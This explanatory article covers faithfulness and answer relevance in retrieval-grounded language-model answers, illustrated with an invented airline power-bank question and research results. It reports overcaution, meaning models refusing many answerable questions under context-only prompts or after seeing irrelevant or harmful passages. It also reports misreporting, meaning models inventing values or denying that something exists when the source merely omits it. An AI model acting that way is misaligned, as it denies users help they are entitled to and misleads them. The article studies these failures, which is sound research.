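# Faithfulness versus answer relevance in grounded language model answers: why source-restricted responses become evasive or partial

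## What do "faithful" and "relevant" mean when a model answers from a source?

In grounded generation, a language model answers a question from a text supplied with the question, such as a contract, a product manual or a web page. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also answer without a text by relying on parametric knowledge. This is the information that training has left in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Parametric knowledge covers a huge range of subjects, but it stops at the date of training, and a reader cannot look up where a given claim came from.

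Two standards apply to a grounded answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports the claims in the answer. Answer relevance is the degree to which the answer addresses the question, including all its parts. When the source contains all the information needed to answer the question, a competent model can usually meet both standards. When some of that information is missing, a model told to use only the source must either leave part of the question unanswered or add a claim that the source does not support.

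### Answering from a supplied text

NotebookLM, Google's research assistant, is a familiar product of this type. Users upload their own files and ask questions about them, and Google promises answers with in-line citations to those sources (*Learn about NotebookLM*). According to eWeek's *NotebookLM Cheat Sheet* (2026), the tool "works only with the files you provide".

When the collection of texts is too large to give to the model, a search step has to choose among them. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual sequence. The builder cuts the documents into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The system converts the question in the same way, picks the few passages whose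 vectors are closest to the question's and, in the simplest version, adds them to the prompt. The model then writes its answer from those passages. If the search misses the one passage that matters, the model's source is missing information that the full collection contains.

RAG was originally meant to let a model use its parameters and an index of documents together, as two kinds of memory, rather than to confine it to the documents. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, where they joined a language model to an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. On one benchmark of factual questions, their system answered correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer, and they counted this as an advantage of the design. Wu and colleagues list nearly the same behaviour, answering from parametric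 memory after a failed search, as a common failure, though Lewis and colleagues were counting only the correct answers.

Source restriction is an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes some version of it in all 1,719 of its test prompts. A typical wording is "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." Under the benchmark's rules, the model should not use outside knowledge even where that knowledge conflicts with the document.

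In an invented example, an airline's baggage page has two rules about power banks (portable phone chargers). Passengers may carry power banks of up to 100 watt-hours (Wh) in cabin baggage, and they need the airline's approval for those of 100 to 160 Wh. A passenger asks the airline's chat assistant whether a 20,000 mAh power bank is allowed on board. The assistant has been instructed to answer using only this page.

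The page gives its limits in watt-hours, a unit of energy. The passenger has a figure in milliampere-hours (mAh), a unit of charge. Getting from one to the other takes a voltage, and the cells in power banks typically run at 3.7 volts:

20,000 mAh × 3.7 V ÷ 1,000 = 74 Wh

So the answer is yes, and the result stays within the limit for any cell voltage up to 5 volts. But the page contains neither the voltage nor the conversion, so it lacks what researchers call sufficient context, meaning enough information for a definite answer.

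### What each standard leaves out

Suppose the airline's web editor drops a zero, and the page now gives the cabin limit as 10 Wh. An assistant that reports a limit of 10 Wh is faithful to the page but wrong. Its answer lacks what researchers call factuality, the degree to which an answer's claims are true of the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, a study of machine-written news summaries. Researchers still differ in how they use these terms. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) follows Maynez and colleagues but notes that other researchers treat the source as the "fact", which makes factuality and faithfulness the same thing. Some studies also count any claim that the source does not support as a "hallucination", while others count only false ones.

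Some tasks require a model to be faithful to a source even when the source is wrong. A summary of a mistaken report, for example, should convey what the report contains. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* with 940 pairs of documents. The documents in each pair were identical except that one made a claim the models would accept and the other made the opposite claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarised about 99% of the documents with the acceptable claim and 66.7% of those with the opposite claim. On safety-related topics Claude often refused the task, which a reader would notice, whereas one version of the open model Tulu 3 reversed the document's claim without any signal in 46.9% of cases. Zahraei and colleagues still counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written and added a separate, explicit disclaimer. For the misprinted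 baggage page, that would mean giving the 10 Wh limit and then saying that it looks like an error.

Relevance has a similar limitation, because a relevant answer can be false. "No, the airline bans all power banks from the cabin" directly addresses the passenger's question, but it is untrue. Es, James and colleagues (2023) state in *Ragas* that their notion of answer relevance does not consider factuality. It penalises answers that are incomplete or contain redundant material. Answer correctness is a separate property, assessed by comparing the answer with an independent record of the right one.

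"Faithful" also has a second sense, which causes confusion. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) uses the term to mean that a model actually used the document it cites. A model might answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document played no part in the answer. Most measures of faithfulness only compare the finished answer with its source, so they cannot detect this, because the text is the same either way.

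### Five replies to the passenger

The assistant could reply to the power-bank question in at least these ways:

- **A.** "Power banks up to 100 Wh may go in cabin baggage, and those of 100 to 160 Wh need approval. The page has no conversion from mAh to watt-hours, so it does not settle which rule covers yours."
- **B.** "Please check with the airline before you travel."
- **C.** "Yes, most likely. The page allows up to 100 Wh. It has no conversion from mAh, but power banks usually have 3.7 V cells (this is general knowledge, not from the page), which makes yours about 74 Wh."
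- **D.** "Yes. A 20,000 mAh power bank holds 74 Wh, which is under the 100 Wh limit for cabin baggage."
- **E.** "Yes. According to the page, the limit for cabin baggage is 20,000 mAh."

If the page states the airline's rules correctly, the replies compare as follows.

| Reply | Faithful to the page? | Relevant to the question? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: partial, names the gap | Yes | In part: gives the rules but no verdict | Yes |
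| B: evasive | Makes no claim to check | Hardly | Makes no claim to check |
| C: full, outside step labelled | Yes for the limit; the voltage and the 74 Wh come from elsewhere, openly | Yes | Yes, for typical cells |
| D: full, outside step unlabelled | Yes for the limit; the 74 Wh comes from elsewhere, silently | Yes | Yes, for typical cells |
| E: invented rule | No | Yes | The "yes" is right, the rule is false |

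Reply A is a partial answer, though under a strict reading of the instruction the assistant can offer little more. It is less relevant than a full answer because the passenger asked a yes-or-no question and got neither. Es and colleagues created the low-relevance examples in their test set by telling ChatGPT to answer "in an incomplete manner". Naming the missing information still helps, because the passenger now knows to look for a watt-hour figure on the power bank. If the assistant had stopped after the first sentence, the reply would be just as faithful, but the passenger might not realise that the question was still open.

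Reply B makes no claims, so it contains no false ones, but the passenger cannot tell whether the page lacks the answer or the assistant failed to find it. Researchers noticed early that such replies are hard to classify as supported or unsupported. In *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) had people sort about 12,000 chatbot responses and included a separate "generic" category for vague or non-committal ones, which made up 6.4% of the total. They reasoned that a metric should not penalize "I don't know" as heavily as a misleading statement. However, the category groups honest admissions of ignorance with empty pleasantries. Jacovi and colleagues give examples of vague responses that are harder to excuse, because the document in each case did contain the information. One response to a question about why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter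 said only that the company had faced challenges that affected its revenue. The source supports that statement, but it tells the reader nothing about what the challenges were.

Replies C and D contain the same reasoning, and researchers have disagreed about the status of such replies since these terms were introduced. Maynez and colleagues called a true statement absent from the source a "factual hallucination". One of their summarising systems, for example, correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although the article gave no year. They found no consensus among researchers on whether to tolerate such additions, but argued for accepting them where they make a better summary. However, over 90% of the additions in their data that came from outside the article were wrong, which gives strict readers a good reason to object.

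Models have improved a great deal since 2020, and true additions now make up a larger share of what they write. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduced the label "Out-Dependent" for a sentence that follows from the document only when combined with outside knowledge. In one example, an article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected six green jackets, and a summary stated that he had won the Masters six times. Readers who know that the winner of the Masters gets a green jacket will recognize a sound inference, but to anyone else the claim is unsupported. Across the models in the study, about 9% of summary sentences were Out-Dependent. For comparison, GPT-5 hallucinated in about 6% of its sentences. These figures come from ordinary summaries, so they do not show how often a model would fill a gap like the missing voltage.

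The 74 Wh in replies C and D is Out-Dependent in this way. The 3.7 volts is typical but not universal, so "yes, most likely" follows from the page plus general knowledge, while D's flat "yes" slightly overstates the case. The label in C does not make the page support the 3.7 volts, so a test that checks each claim against the page will find the same unsupported step in both replies. C is considerably more useful to the passenger because it shows which step to check.

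Source restriction exists to prevent replies like E. Ding and colleagues would class its rule as "Fabricated", since neither the page nor any outside knowledge supports it. Its conclusion is right for this passenger only by accident. A second passenger who followed the same rule would needlessly leave a 25,000 mAh power bank at home, though it holds 92.5 Wh at the usual voltage. E is also the reply most likely to get past a hurried reader, because it is short, answers the question and appears to cite the page.

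### Where the two standards came from

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a standard for faithfulness: a system's statement should be "attributable to identified sources". A statement s meets this standard if an ordinary hearer would agree with the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source passage. Human raters first read the output without the source and judged whether they could understand it. They then saw the source and decided whether it supported all of the information in the output. A single unsupported detail was enough to fail the whole output.

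The test permits some inference. A passage that gives George Harrison's date of birth and an album's release date supports a statement of his age at the time, even though the reader has to do the subtraction. Rashkin and colleagues found other cases harder. They imagined a source that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a statement that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is easy, but the reader also has to know that these three films make up the trilogy. The power bank example has the same problem, because the reader may do the multiplication but has to know the 3.7 volts already. Raters were instructed to assume nothing beyond what the text conveyed, so "According to the page, a 20,000 mAh power bank may go in the cabin" would probably fail.

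Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and relevance to other measures. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind trained a model called GopherCite to back its answers with quotations. Human raters separately judged whether each answer was "plausible", meaning a reasonable, on-topic reply, and whether it was "supported" by the quotation. On a selection of factual questions, 80% of the answers met both criteria. Menick and colleagues acknowledged that answers meeting both could still be false, because a quotation can support a false claim.

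Faithfulness was already an established term in summarisation research when Es and colleagues paired it with answer relevance in 2023. Ragas, their tool for testing RAG systems, uses a language model to estimate the two separately. It estimates faithfulness by checking an answer's statements against the source, and answer relevance by comparing the answer with the question. It also rates how little irrelevant material the retrieved passages contain. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now sells a filter for grounded answers that makes the same separation. Its *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilter* documentation lists GROUNDING and RELEVANCE as distinct types, each with a threshold that the customer sets. AWS cautions on its news blog that higher thresholds block more responses, and suggests them for uses such as finance, where customers have little tolerance for error.

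The definitions of faithfulness and relevance don't determine how much of one to give up for the other. Wu and colleagues describe a trade-off between the two and argue that the right balance depends on the application. Legal and medical question answering calls for strict adherence to the source, while brainstorming and creative writing can be less strict. This is a survey's judgement, not an experimental result, but it is hard to dispute. The airline case suggests that the right balance may also vary within a single application. The passenger needs the 100 Wh limit to come only from the airline's page, because only the airline can set it, whereas the voltage of a lithium cell is the same whichever source supplies it.

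## Why does restricting a model to a source make its answers thin or evasive?

The facts needed for a full answer may come from the source, the user's question, or the model's training. An unrestricted model can combine all three, but a restricted one may use only what the source states or implies and what the user has said. The restriction has no effect when the source covers everything the question needs, and no instruction can supply a fact that is also missing from the model's parametric knowledge (what it learned in training). The restriction excludes facts that the model knows and the source lacks. How much of the answer is lost depends on how much the rest of it relies on those facts.

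### Separate parts and chains

Suppose a passenger asks the airline's assistant how large a power bank may go in the cabin, which sizes need the airline's approval, what a watt-hour is, and how to calculate watt-hours from the figures on a label. The baggage page covers the first two questions. The other two require general knowledge, which the model has but may not use. Its answer is therefore partial, but the two parts it can give are as useful to the passenger as they would be in a full answer.

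The original question, whether a 20,000 mAh power bank is allowed on board, also depends on four facts: the capacity, the 100 Wh limit, the voltage of the cells and the conversion formula. The passenger has given the capacity and the limit is on the page, so the assistant again has two of the four. But this time it can't give a partial answer, because without the voltage and the formula it can't convert the capacity to watt-hours and compare it with the limit.

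An assistant can sometimes give a conditional answer when the source lacks a fact it needs. If the page gave the formula but not the voltage, the assistant could use the 100 Wh limit to calculate the highest voltage allowed, 5 volts. The answer "Yes, if its cells run at 5 volts or less" is faithful to such a page, and the passenger can check the voltage on the label.

The gap between the two cases widens as questions need more facts. Suppose a question needs five, and the source contains each one with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others. If the facts are separate parts, the model can answer four of the five on average. If they are links in a chain, it can reach the conclusion only when all five are present:

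0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

So the restricted model can answer completely about a third of the time. The real drop is less steep than this because missing facts tend to cluster, as a page that skips a topic usually omits several facts about it. Even so, questions that take several steps are the most likely to lose a complete answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) accounts for this by requiring a sufficient source to contain what a complete answer needs, "including any intermediate facts".

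The wording of a restriction can make a model treat separate parts of a question as a chain, so that one missing part blocks the whole answer. Many restricted prompts include a phrase for the model to use when the source falls short, such as "Not enough information". A model that treats this as a choice between a full answer and the phrase will decline a five-part question whenever one part is missing. With the probabilities above, it would decline two thirds of such questions, even though the source covers four fifths of their parts overall. The passenger with four questions would get "Not enough information" even though the page answers two of them.

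### Where does outside knowledge begin?

A rule that allows whatever the source "implies" leaves it unclear whether arithmetic, unit definitions and well-known facts should count as outside knowledge.

Ding and colleagues give one of the more precise definitions of outside knowledge. Their Out-Dependent label covers only sentences that need facts about the world. It excludes knowledge of language, because nobody can read a document without it. A sentence that relies on knowing that "milli" means a thousandth therefore doesn't get the label, but one that relies on knowing the usual voltage of a lithium cell does.

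Careful readers still disagree about how to classify particular sentences. One news article in Ding and colleagues' data described that year's Booker Prize as the 46th, and a model's summary gave the year as 2014. Annotators for an earlier benchmark had all accepted the summary as consistent with the article, but Ding and colleagues relabelled it Out-Dependent because the reader has to know which year the 46th prize was awarded. Another article mentioned an explosion at a chemical plant in July 2013, and a summary called it the plant's "last" one. The word "last" also requires outside knowledge, because the article can't show whether another explosion came later.

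Their results also show roughly how much a stricter reading removes. On average, 61% of the summary sentences restated something in the document, so a rule that allowed only restatement would keep just those. Allowing implications would raise this to 74%, and allowing the Out-Dependent sentences too would bring it to about 83%. These shares again come from summaries, not answers to questions.

The models brought outside knowledge into those summaries even though their prompt included the sentence "You must stick to the answers provided solely by the text". When Ding and colleagues then asked language models to classify the sentences, the models mostly mistook Out-Dependent ones for faithful ones. Ding and colleagues suggest that the models may be unaware of using their own knowledge. If so, a model can't follow a source restriction exactly, however clear the wording.

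Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that a blanket instruction such as "do not infer" can make the model fail at basic logic or arithmetic, or fail to combine facts from different parts of a document. It recommends telling the model to calculate and deduce from the text but not to use outside information. The guide also has a much stricter template for contexts that contradict the real world, such as a premise that crabs are fictional. This template forbids the model from using its own knowledge, common sense or inference, and requires it to reply that the information is not available unless the exact answer is written in the context.

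The table applies four readings of the rule, from strictest to loosest, to three versions of the passenger's question. Each reading allows everything that the readings above it allow.

| What the assistant may use | "My power bank is 74 Wh" | "It's 20,000 mAh at 3.7 V" | "It's 20,000 mAh" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only what the page states outright | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| Deduction and arithmetic | Yes | No verdict | No verdict |
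| Definitions of units | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the cells run at 5 V or less |
| Common facts about power banks | Yes | Yes | Yes, most likely |

The top row follows Google's strict template literally. The page never mentions 74 Wh, so even going from "up to 100 Wh" to "74 Wh is fine" is an inference. Few people who write "answer only from this page" want that result. The second row follows the wording that Google recommends. The third row is the hardest to classify, because it requires multiplying volts by ampere-hours to get watt-hours. Ding and colleagues would allow this if it counts as knowing what a unit means, but not if it counts as knowing physics. If an airline's restriction doesn't cover such cases, the decision is left to the model.

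### What models do under the rule

Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, measured what happens when a model takes the restriction literally. The study used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per parameter to run on an ordinary laptop. Fasolino told it to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to say "Not enough information". The questions were about well-known people and places. The model ran 147 times in each of three conditions: with no passages, with passages retrieved by a search on the question, and with true but off-topic passages.

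| Condition | Correct | Abstained | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passages; told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% | 16.3% |
| Retrieved passages; told to use only these | 77.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Irrelevant passages; told to use only these | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The model did slightly better with no passages than with retrieved ones. With retrieved passages, it failed on eight questions that it had answered correctly from memory. In all eight cases, the search had missed the relevant passage. Asked which team the American football player Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them.

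The last column, which is 100% minus the other two, is more favourable to the restriction. Correct answers fell by about six percentage points, but so did wrong answers, meaning replies that were neither correct nor abstentions. On these questions, the restricted system lost roughly one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

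When given irrelevant passages, the model abstained on every question, even though it could answer most of them from memory. Fasolino concludes that the passages replace the model's own knowledge rather than compete with it.

The exact percentages are a weak basis for generalising. The 147 runs in each condition cover only 37 distinct questions, so the six-point difference rests on a handful of them. The condition without passages also had to use a different instruction, since "answer only from the context" is meaningless when there is no context. The questions were about famous subjects, which models remember best. The same model would have known little about an airline's internal rules. The total abstention on irrelevant passages is harder to attribute to chance, but that condition also used a strict instruction. Fasolino did not test irrelevant passages with a looser instruction, so the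 experiment can't show how much the passages and the instruction each contributed.

A side experiment in *DECLINECRAFT* by Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the instruction. The benchmark tests whether models acknowledge gaps in their knowledge of the video game Minecraft, and its standard prompt lets them draw on their training as well as retrieved text. For the side experiment, Thakur and colleagues replaced this prompt with a context-only one from *RefusalBench* by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025). They tested six open-weight models in nine configurations, counting a model separately with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Each question came with a single retrieved passage.

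Under the context-only prompt, the configurations declined 93–99% of 243 questions that were unanswerable from the game's documentation as of the benchmark's cut-off date. They also declined 33–78% of 299 questions that were answerable from it, compared with 5–19% under the standard prompt.

Many of those extra refusals were correct under the rule. The search returned the passage the question was based on in only 46% of the answerable cases, and in the rest a model following the rule would usually have had to decline. Thakur and colleagues point out that a context-only instruction reduces the task to deciding whether the retrieved passage contains the answer. These refusals still left players without answers that the game's wiki could have provided.

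Missing passages can't explain the whole range of refusal rates, though. The search missed the passage for 54% of the answerable questions, but the configuration that refused most often declined 78%. It was therefore too cautious on at least 24% of the answerable questions, which is about half of those whose passage the search had found. With the same prompt, the configuration that refused least often declined only 33%, so it answered at least 21% of the questions without the original passage. It may have found the same fact in the passage it was given, or it may have used its own knowledge against instructions.

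The two prompts differ in more than the restriction. Muhamed and colleagues ask the model either to answer or to give one of several refusal codes, and offering these codes might encourage the model to choose one. The restriction probably explains most of the change from 5–19% to 33–78%, given its size, but the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Evasion that the rule does not explain

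If the airline's page did include a conversion table for common power banks, and the assistant still told the passenger to check with the airline, the source restriction would not be to blame. Models also give thin or evasive answers when they have the information they need and are allowed to use it.

One reason is that models misjudge whether the source is sufficient. Thakur and colleagues describe a video game player who asks which mob (creature) would make a cave spider run away. The top retrieved passage included the fact that cave spiders "are scared of armadillos". Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replied that the context did not contain the answer, even though its prompt also allowed it to use its own knowledge.

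Muhamed and colleagues studied this kind of misjudgement more systematically. They started with 100 questions and passages that several leading models had all handled correctly, then introduced flaws such as ambiguity, contradiction or missing information. Some flaws were mild enough that a competent model should still have answered, while others left no reliable answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, wrongly refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, but missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made. Among the other models, too, those that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (the correlation was −0.78).

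The models were also poor at identifying what was wrong, using "missing information" as a catch-all, often when the question was ambiguous or the source had the wrong level of detail. A user told that the document lacks the information may look for another document when rephrasing the question would have been enough.

Irrelevant text can also make a model more likely to refuse to answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave simple factual questions to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. It refused 2.7% of them when it had no passages and 36.3% when it had ten irrelevant ones. It refused 35.5% of the questions it knew well enough to answer unaided. Replacing one of the ten passages with a relevant one reduced refusals to zero. The same effect may have contributed to the total abstention Fasolino observed.

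Training can strengthen this caution. Zhou and colleagues used R-tuning, which trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong. When the model was given ten irrelevant passages, this training raised over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8%. It made the model decline more readily without teaching it to ignore useless text and rely on what it knew.

Safety training adds a different kind of caution, unrelated to whether the source is sufficient. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model from Meta, refused harmless questions more often as more of the retrieved passages contained harmful material. One harmful passage between two harmless ones doubled the rate. An airline's assistant with this tendency might refuse to discuss power banks because its search returned an article on starting battery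 fires. A Qwen model in the same study was hardly affected by such passages, so the problem depends on how developers train the model, not on retrieval alone.

Scoring can also reward abstention. In an earlier version of the study, Fasolino used a measure that counted every abstention as supported by the source, so a model could raise its score just by declining to answer more often.

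## What do models do when the source does not hold the whole answer?

When a source lacks part of the answer, a model can report the gap, fill it from training, guess, or write about something the source does cover. To count how often models do each, researchers first need a way to tell which sources have gaps. Checking that a source is on the right topic isn't enough, since the airline's baggage page covers power banks but doesn't give the voltage.

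### Deciding whether a source is sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed a definition of sufficient context that doesn't require an answer key. A source gives sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the source. "Plausible" means only that the answer could be an answer to the question, so the answer to a question about someone's birthplace must be a place.

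The definition doesn't require A′ to be true. The misprinted baggage page, with its 10 Wh limit, is sufficient for the question "What is the cabin limit?" even though the answer it supports is wrong. Joren and colleagues chose this deliberately, because a system in use has the question and the source but not the right answer.

When a question takes several steps to answer, the source has to include the facts that connect those steps. A source that states only that Bob's mother was born in New York isn't enough to answer where Bob was born. It becomes enough if it also states that Bob's mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

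A source can be sufficient despite ambiguity. Suppose someone asks which sport Mia plays, and the source describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. The source is sufficient because it has an answer for whichever Mia the user means. But "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the source adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

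The train example works only for a reader who knows that Marseille is in France, so the definition allows some common knowledge. But Joren and colleagues class a source as insufficient when the question needs specialised knowledge that the source lacks. They don't say where common knowledge ends and specialised knowledge begins, which leaves the same uncertainty as a rule to use only what the source "implies".

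They then tested whether a model could apply the definition. People labelled 115 question-source pairs chosen to be difficult. After seeing one worked example, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with 93% of the labels. A simpler method, which searches the source for the text of the known right answer, agreed with 81%.

Joren and colleagues used this automatic rater on three established question sets. It rated 77.4% of the sources as sufficient in FreshQA, which pairs questions about changing facts with hand-picked web pages. It rated only 44.6% as sufficient in Musique, a set of multi-step questions, even though Musique comes with its own passages and the researchers used only questions labelled answerable. A low score on such a test may therefore be due to the sources as much as the model.

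### Right answers from insufficient sources

The study's main prompt told models to answer "using only the provided search results", but the leading models of 2024 still correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose sources were insufficient.

Joren and colleagues found several reasons for this. On some questions, such as which of two bands has more members, the model had a good chance of guessing right. On others, the source held part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. One question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in a television series. The source listed the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model had to know the role already. Models could also answer many of the questions without a source, and in some cases the rater had mislabelled the source.

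Most of these answers break the source restriction, like reply D to the passenger, which used a voltage from outside the source without marking it as such. A system that blocked every answer from an insufficient source would lose them, so Joren and colleagues combined the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence to decide which answers to allow.

The share of correct answers depends heavily on the questions. On the 115 hand-labelled pairs, which Joren and colleagues describe as context-dependent, the same models did much worse without a sufficient source.

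| Model | Source | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Sufficient | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% |
| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | Sufficient | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| | Insufficient | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Sufficient | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% |
| | Insufficient | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |

Each row covers only 50 to 65 questions, so differences of a few points between models mean little. The gap between 10–23% here and 35–62% on the larger sets is too big to be noise. A model is unlikely to have memorised an airline's internal rules, so they are more like the hand-labelled questions.

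### Does retrieval make models abstain more or less?

Joren and colleagues reported that models abstained less often when given retrieved passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstentions fell from 84.1% of questions to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. They suggested that having any context may make a model more confident, and so more likely to answer wrongly when it should abstain.

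The Minecraft benchmark DECLINECRAFT (2026) seems to show the opposite. Thakur and colleagues gave 27 models 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions. They ran 13 of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 40 configurations. On average, the configurations correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search that returned five passages. The rise was statistically significant in 38 of the 40.

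Both results can hold, partly because the two studies count abstentions on different questions. Every question in Joren and colleagues' three sets has a known answer, and their abstention rates combine questions with sufficient and insufficient sources. Abstentions should fall when a search finds the answer. Gemini's 100% abstention rate came from FreshQA. If its 18.6% rate did too, it was close to the share of FreshQA questions with insufficient sources, about 23%. The fall itself is not a sign of overconfidence, though these rates don't show whether Gemini abstained on the right questions.

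Thakur and colleagues wrote their unanswerable questions so that abstaining would be the only right response. The search covered the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025, and the questions asked about pages created after that date. They also tested whether models could answer from memory, without retrieval. The best model got 19.8% right, but its training data ended in June 2024, so it was probably guessing from how similar items work.

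In this study as well, retrieval reduced abstentions on the 700 answerable questions, from 9.4% to 2.7%. It increased abstentions only on the questions that had no answer.

The prompts also differed. When Joren and colleagues supplied search results, their prompt required the reply to end with "The answer is:" and offered no wording for declining. Thakur and colleagues told models, with and without retrieval, to decline if they lacked the answer and gave them a sentence for doing so, which probably made declining more likely.

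The quality of the passages matters too. Besides the refusals of their small Qwen model, Zhou and colleagues recorded its right and wrong answers.

| Passages supplied | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Ten irrelevant | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 99% | 0% | 1% |

These figures cover only questions the model could be expected to answer from its own knowledge. Adding ten irrelevant passages more than doubled its wrong answers. Counting only refusals would make the model look cautious, although it was mostly confused by the irrelevant text. The main results are for models with about 7 billion parameters, and larger models may be less affected by irrelevant text.

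### Denying what the source leaves out

In one of the unanswerable Minecraft questions, a player on horseback asks how many armor points copper horse armor would provide. The answer is 4, but the wiki first documented this item in July 2025, and the search could return only older pages, which list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor.

Google's Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and listed only the other types of horse armor. Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, with step-by-step reasoning on, replied that copper horse armor was "not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore give 0 points, then offered the value for golden horse armor. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which was given no passages, invented a value of 8.

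Thakur and colleagues call the Qwen reply a premise denial, because the model denies that something in the question exists when its sources merely don't mention it. An airline's assistant would make the same mistake if it told a passenger that a new baggage allowance did not exist because last month's page didn't list it. The passenger might have the announcement and ignore the reply. Thakur and colleagues worry more about AI agents that act on such answers, because an agent may not detect that the denial is unsupported.

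They counted premise denials separately from abstentions, which makes a large difference to the results.

| Response to unanswerable questions | No retrieval | One search |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 17.1% | 56.4% |
| Denied the premise | 32.4% | 13.8% |
| Answered anyway | 50.5% | 29.8% |

Nearly half of the 39-point rise in abstentions corresponds to a fall in premise denials. If both counted as declining, the rate would have risen about 21 points, from 49.5% to 70.2%. This looser rule is reasonable if the only aim is to stop models from inventing values, but it treats premise denials as acceptable even though they mislead the user in another way.

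Retrieval probably helps because it lets the model see what the source lacks. A page that lists four kinds of horse armor gives the model a reason to notice that copper is not among them. But related passages can mislead the model. Each question begins with a short description of what the player is doing, which draws the search towards familiar pages. When Thakur and colleagues removed these descriptions, correct abstention rose for all ten models they tested, from an average of 50.9% to 57.4%. Letting models request more searches lowered correct abstention from 56.4% to 46.4% across the 40 configurations. Real users often explain their situation before asking a question, so tests with bare questions may overstate how often models abstain.

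The results rely on a language model to sort the replies. It agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 sampled replies. Most disagreements were about replies that began with the prescribed refusal and then denied the premise anyway.

### Sources with other kinds of flaw

RefusalBench (2025), the test in which GPT-4o refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered, covers six ways a source can fall short, including missing information. The examples here are invented for the airline's page.

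| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The page allows power banks "in the case", which could mean a phone case or a suitcase |
| Contradiction | The page gives the limit as 100 Wh in one place and 160 Wh in another |
| Missing information | The page gives no limit |
| False premise | The passenger asks what the power-bank fee is, but the page states that there is none |
| Wrong level of detail | The passenger asks for the average size of power banks on board, but the page mentions only two |
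| Request for opinion or prediction | The passenger asks which permitted power bank looks nicest |

In the false-premise case, the reverse of premise denial, the assistant should correct the passenger's assumption because the page contradicts it. If the page didn't mention a fee, the assistant would have no basis for ruling one out.

Muhamed and colleagues produced each flaw at three intensities. At low intensity, a competent model should resolve the problem and answer. For a contradiction, the page might mark the 160 Wh figure as last year's limit. At medium intensity the flaw clearly rules out an answer, and at high intensity it is severe, often a logical paradox. A model is too cautious if it refuses at all three levels, and it fails to detect the flaws if it always answers.

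To score on refusal accuracy, the main measure, a model must refuse and choose the right one of six reasons. On questions with a single passage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 73.0%. On questions with several passages, its score fell to 36.1%, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4%.

These scores understate how often models refused, because a refusal with the wrong reason counts as a failure. On the single-passage test, GPT-4o missed very few necessary refusals but identified the reason with only 54.1% accuracy. With several passages, models also failed to refuse at all much more often, so wrong reasons only partly explain the lower scores there.

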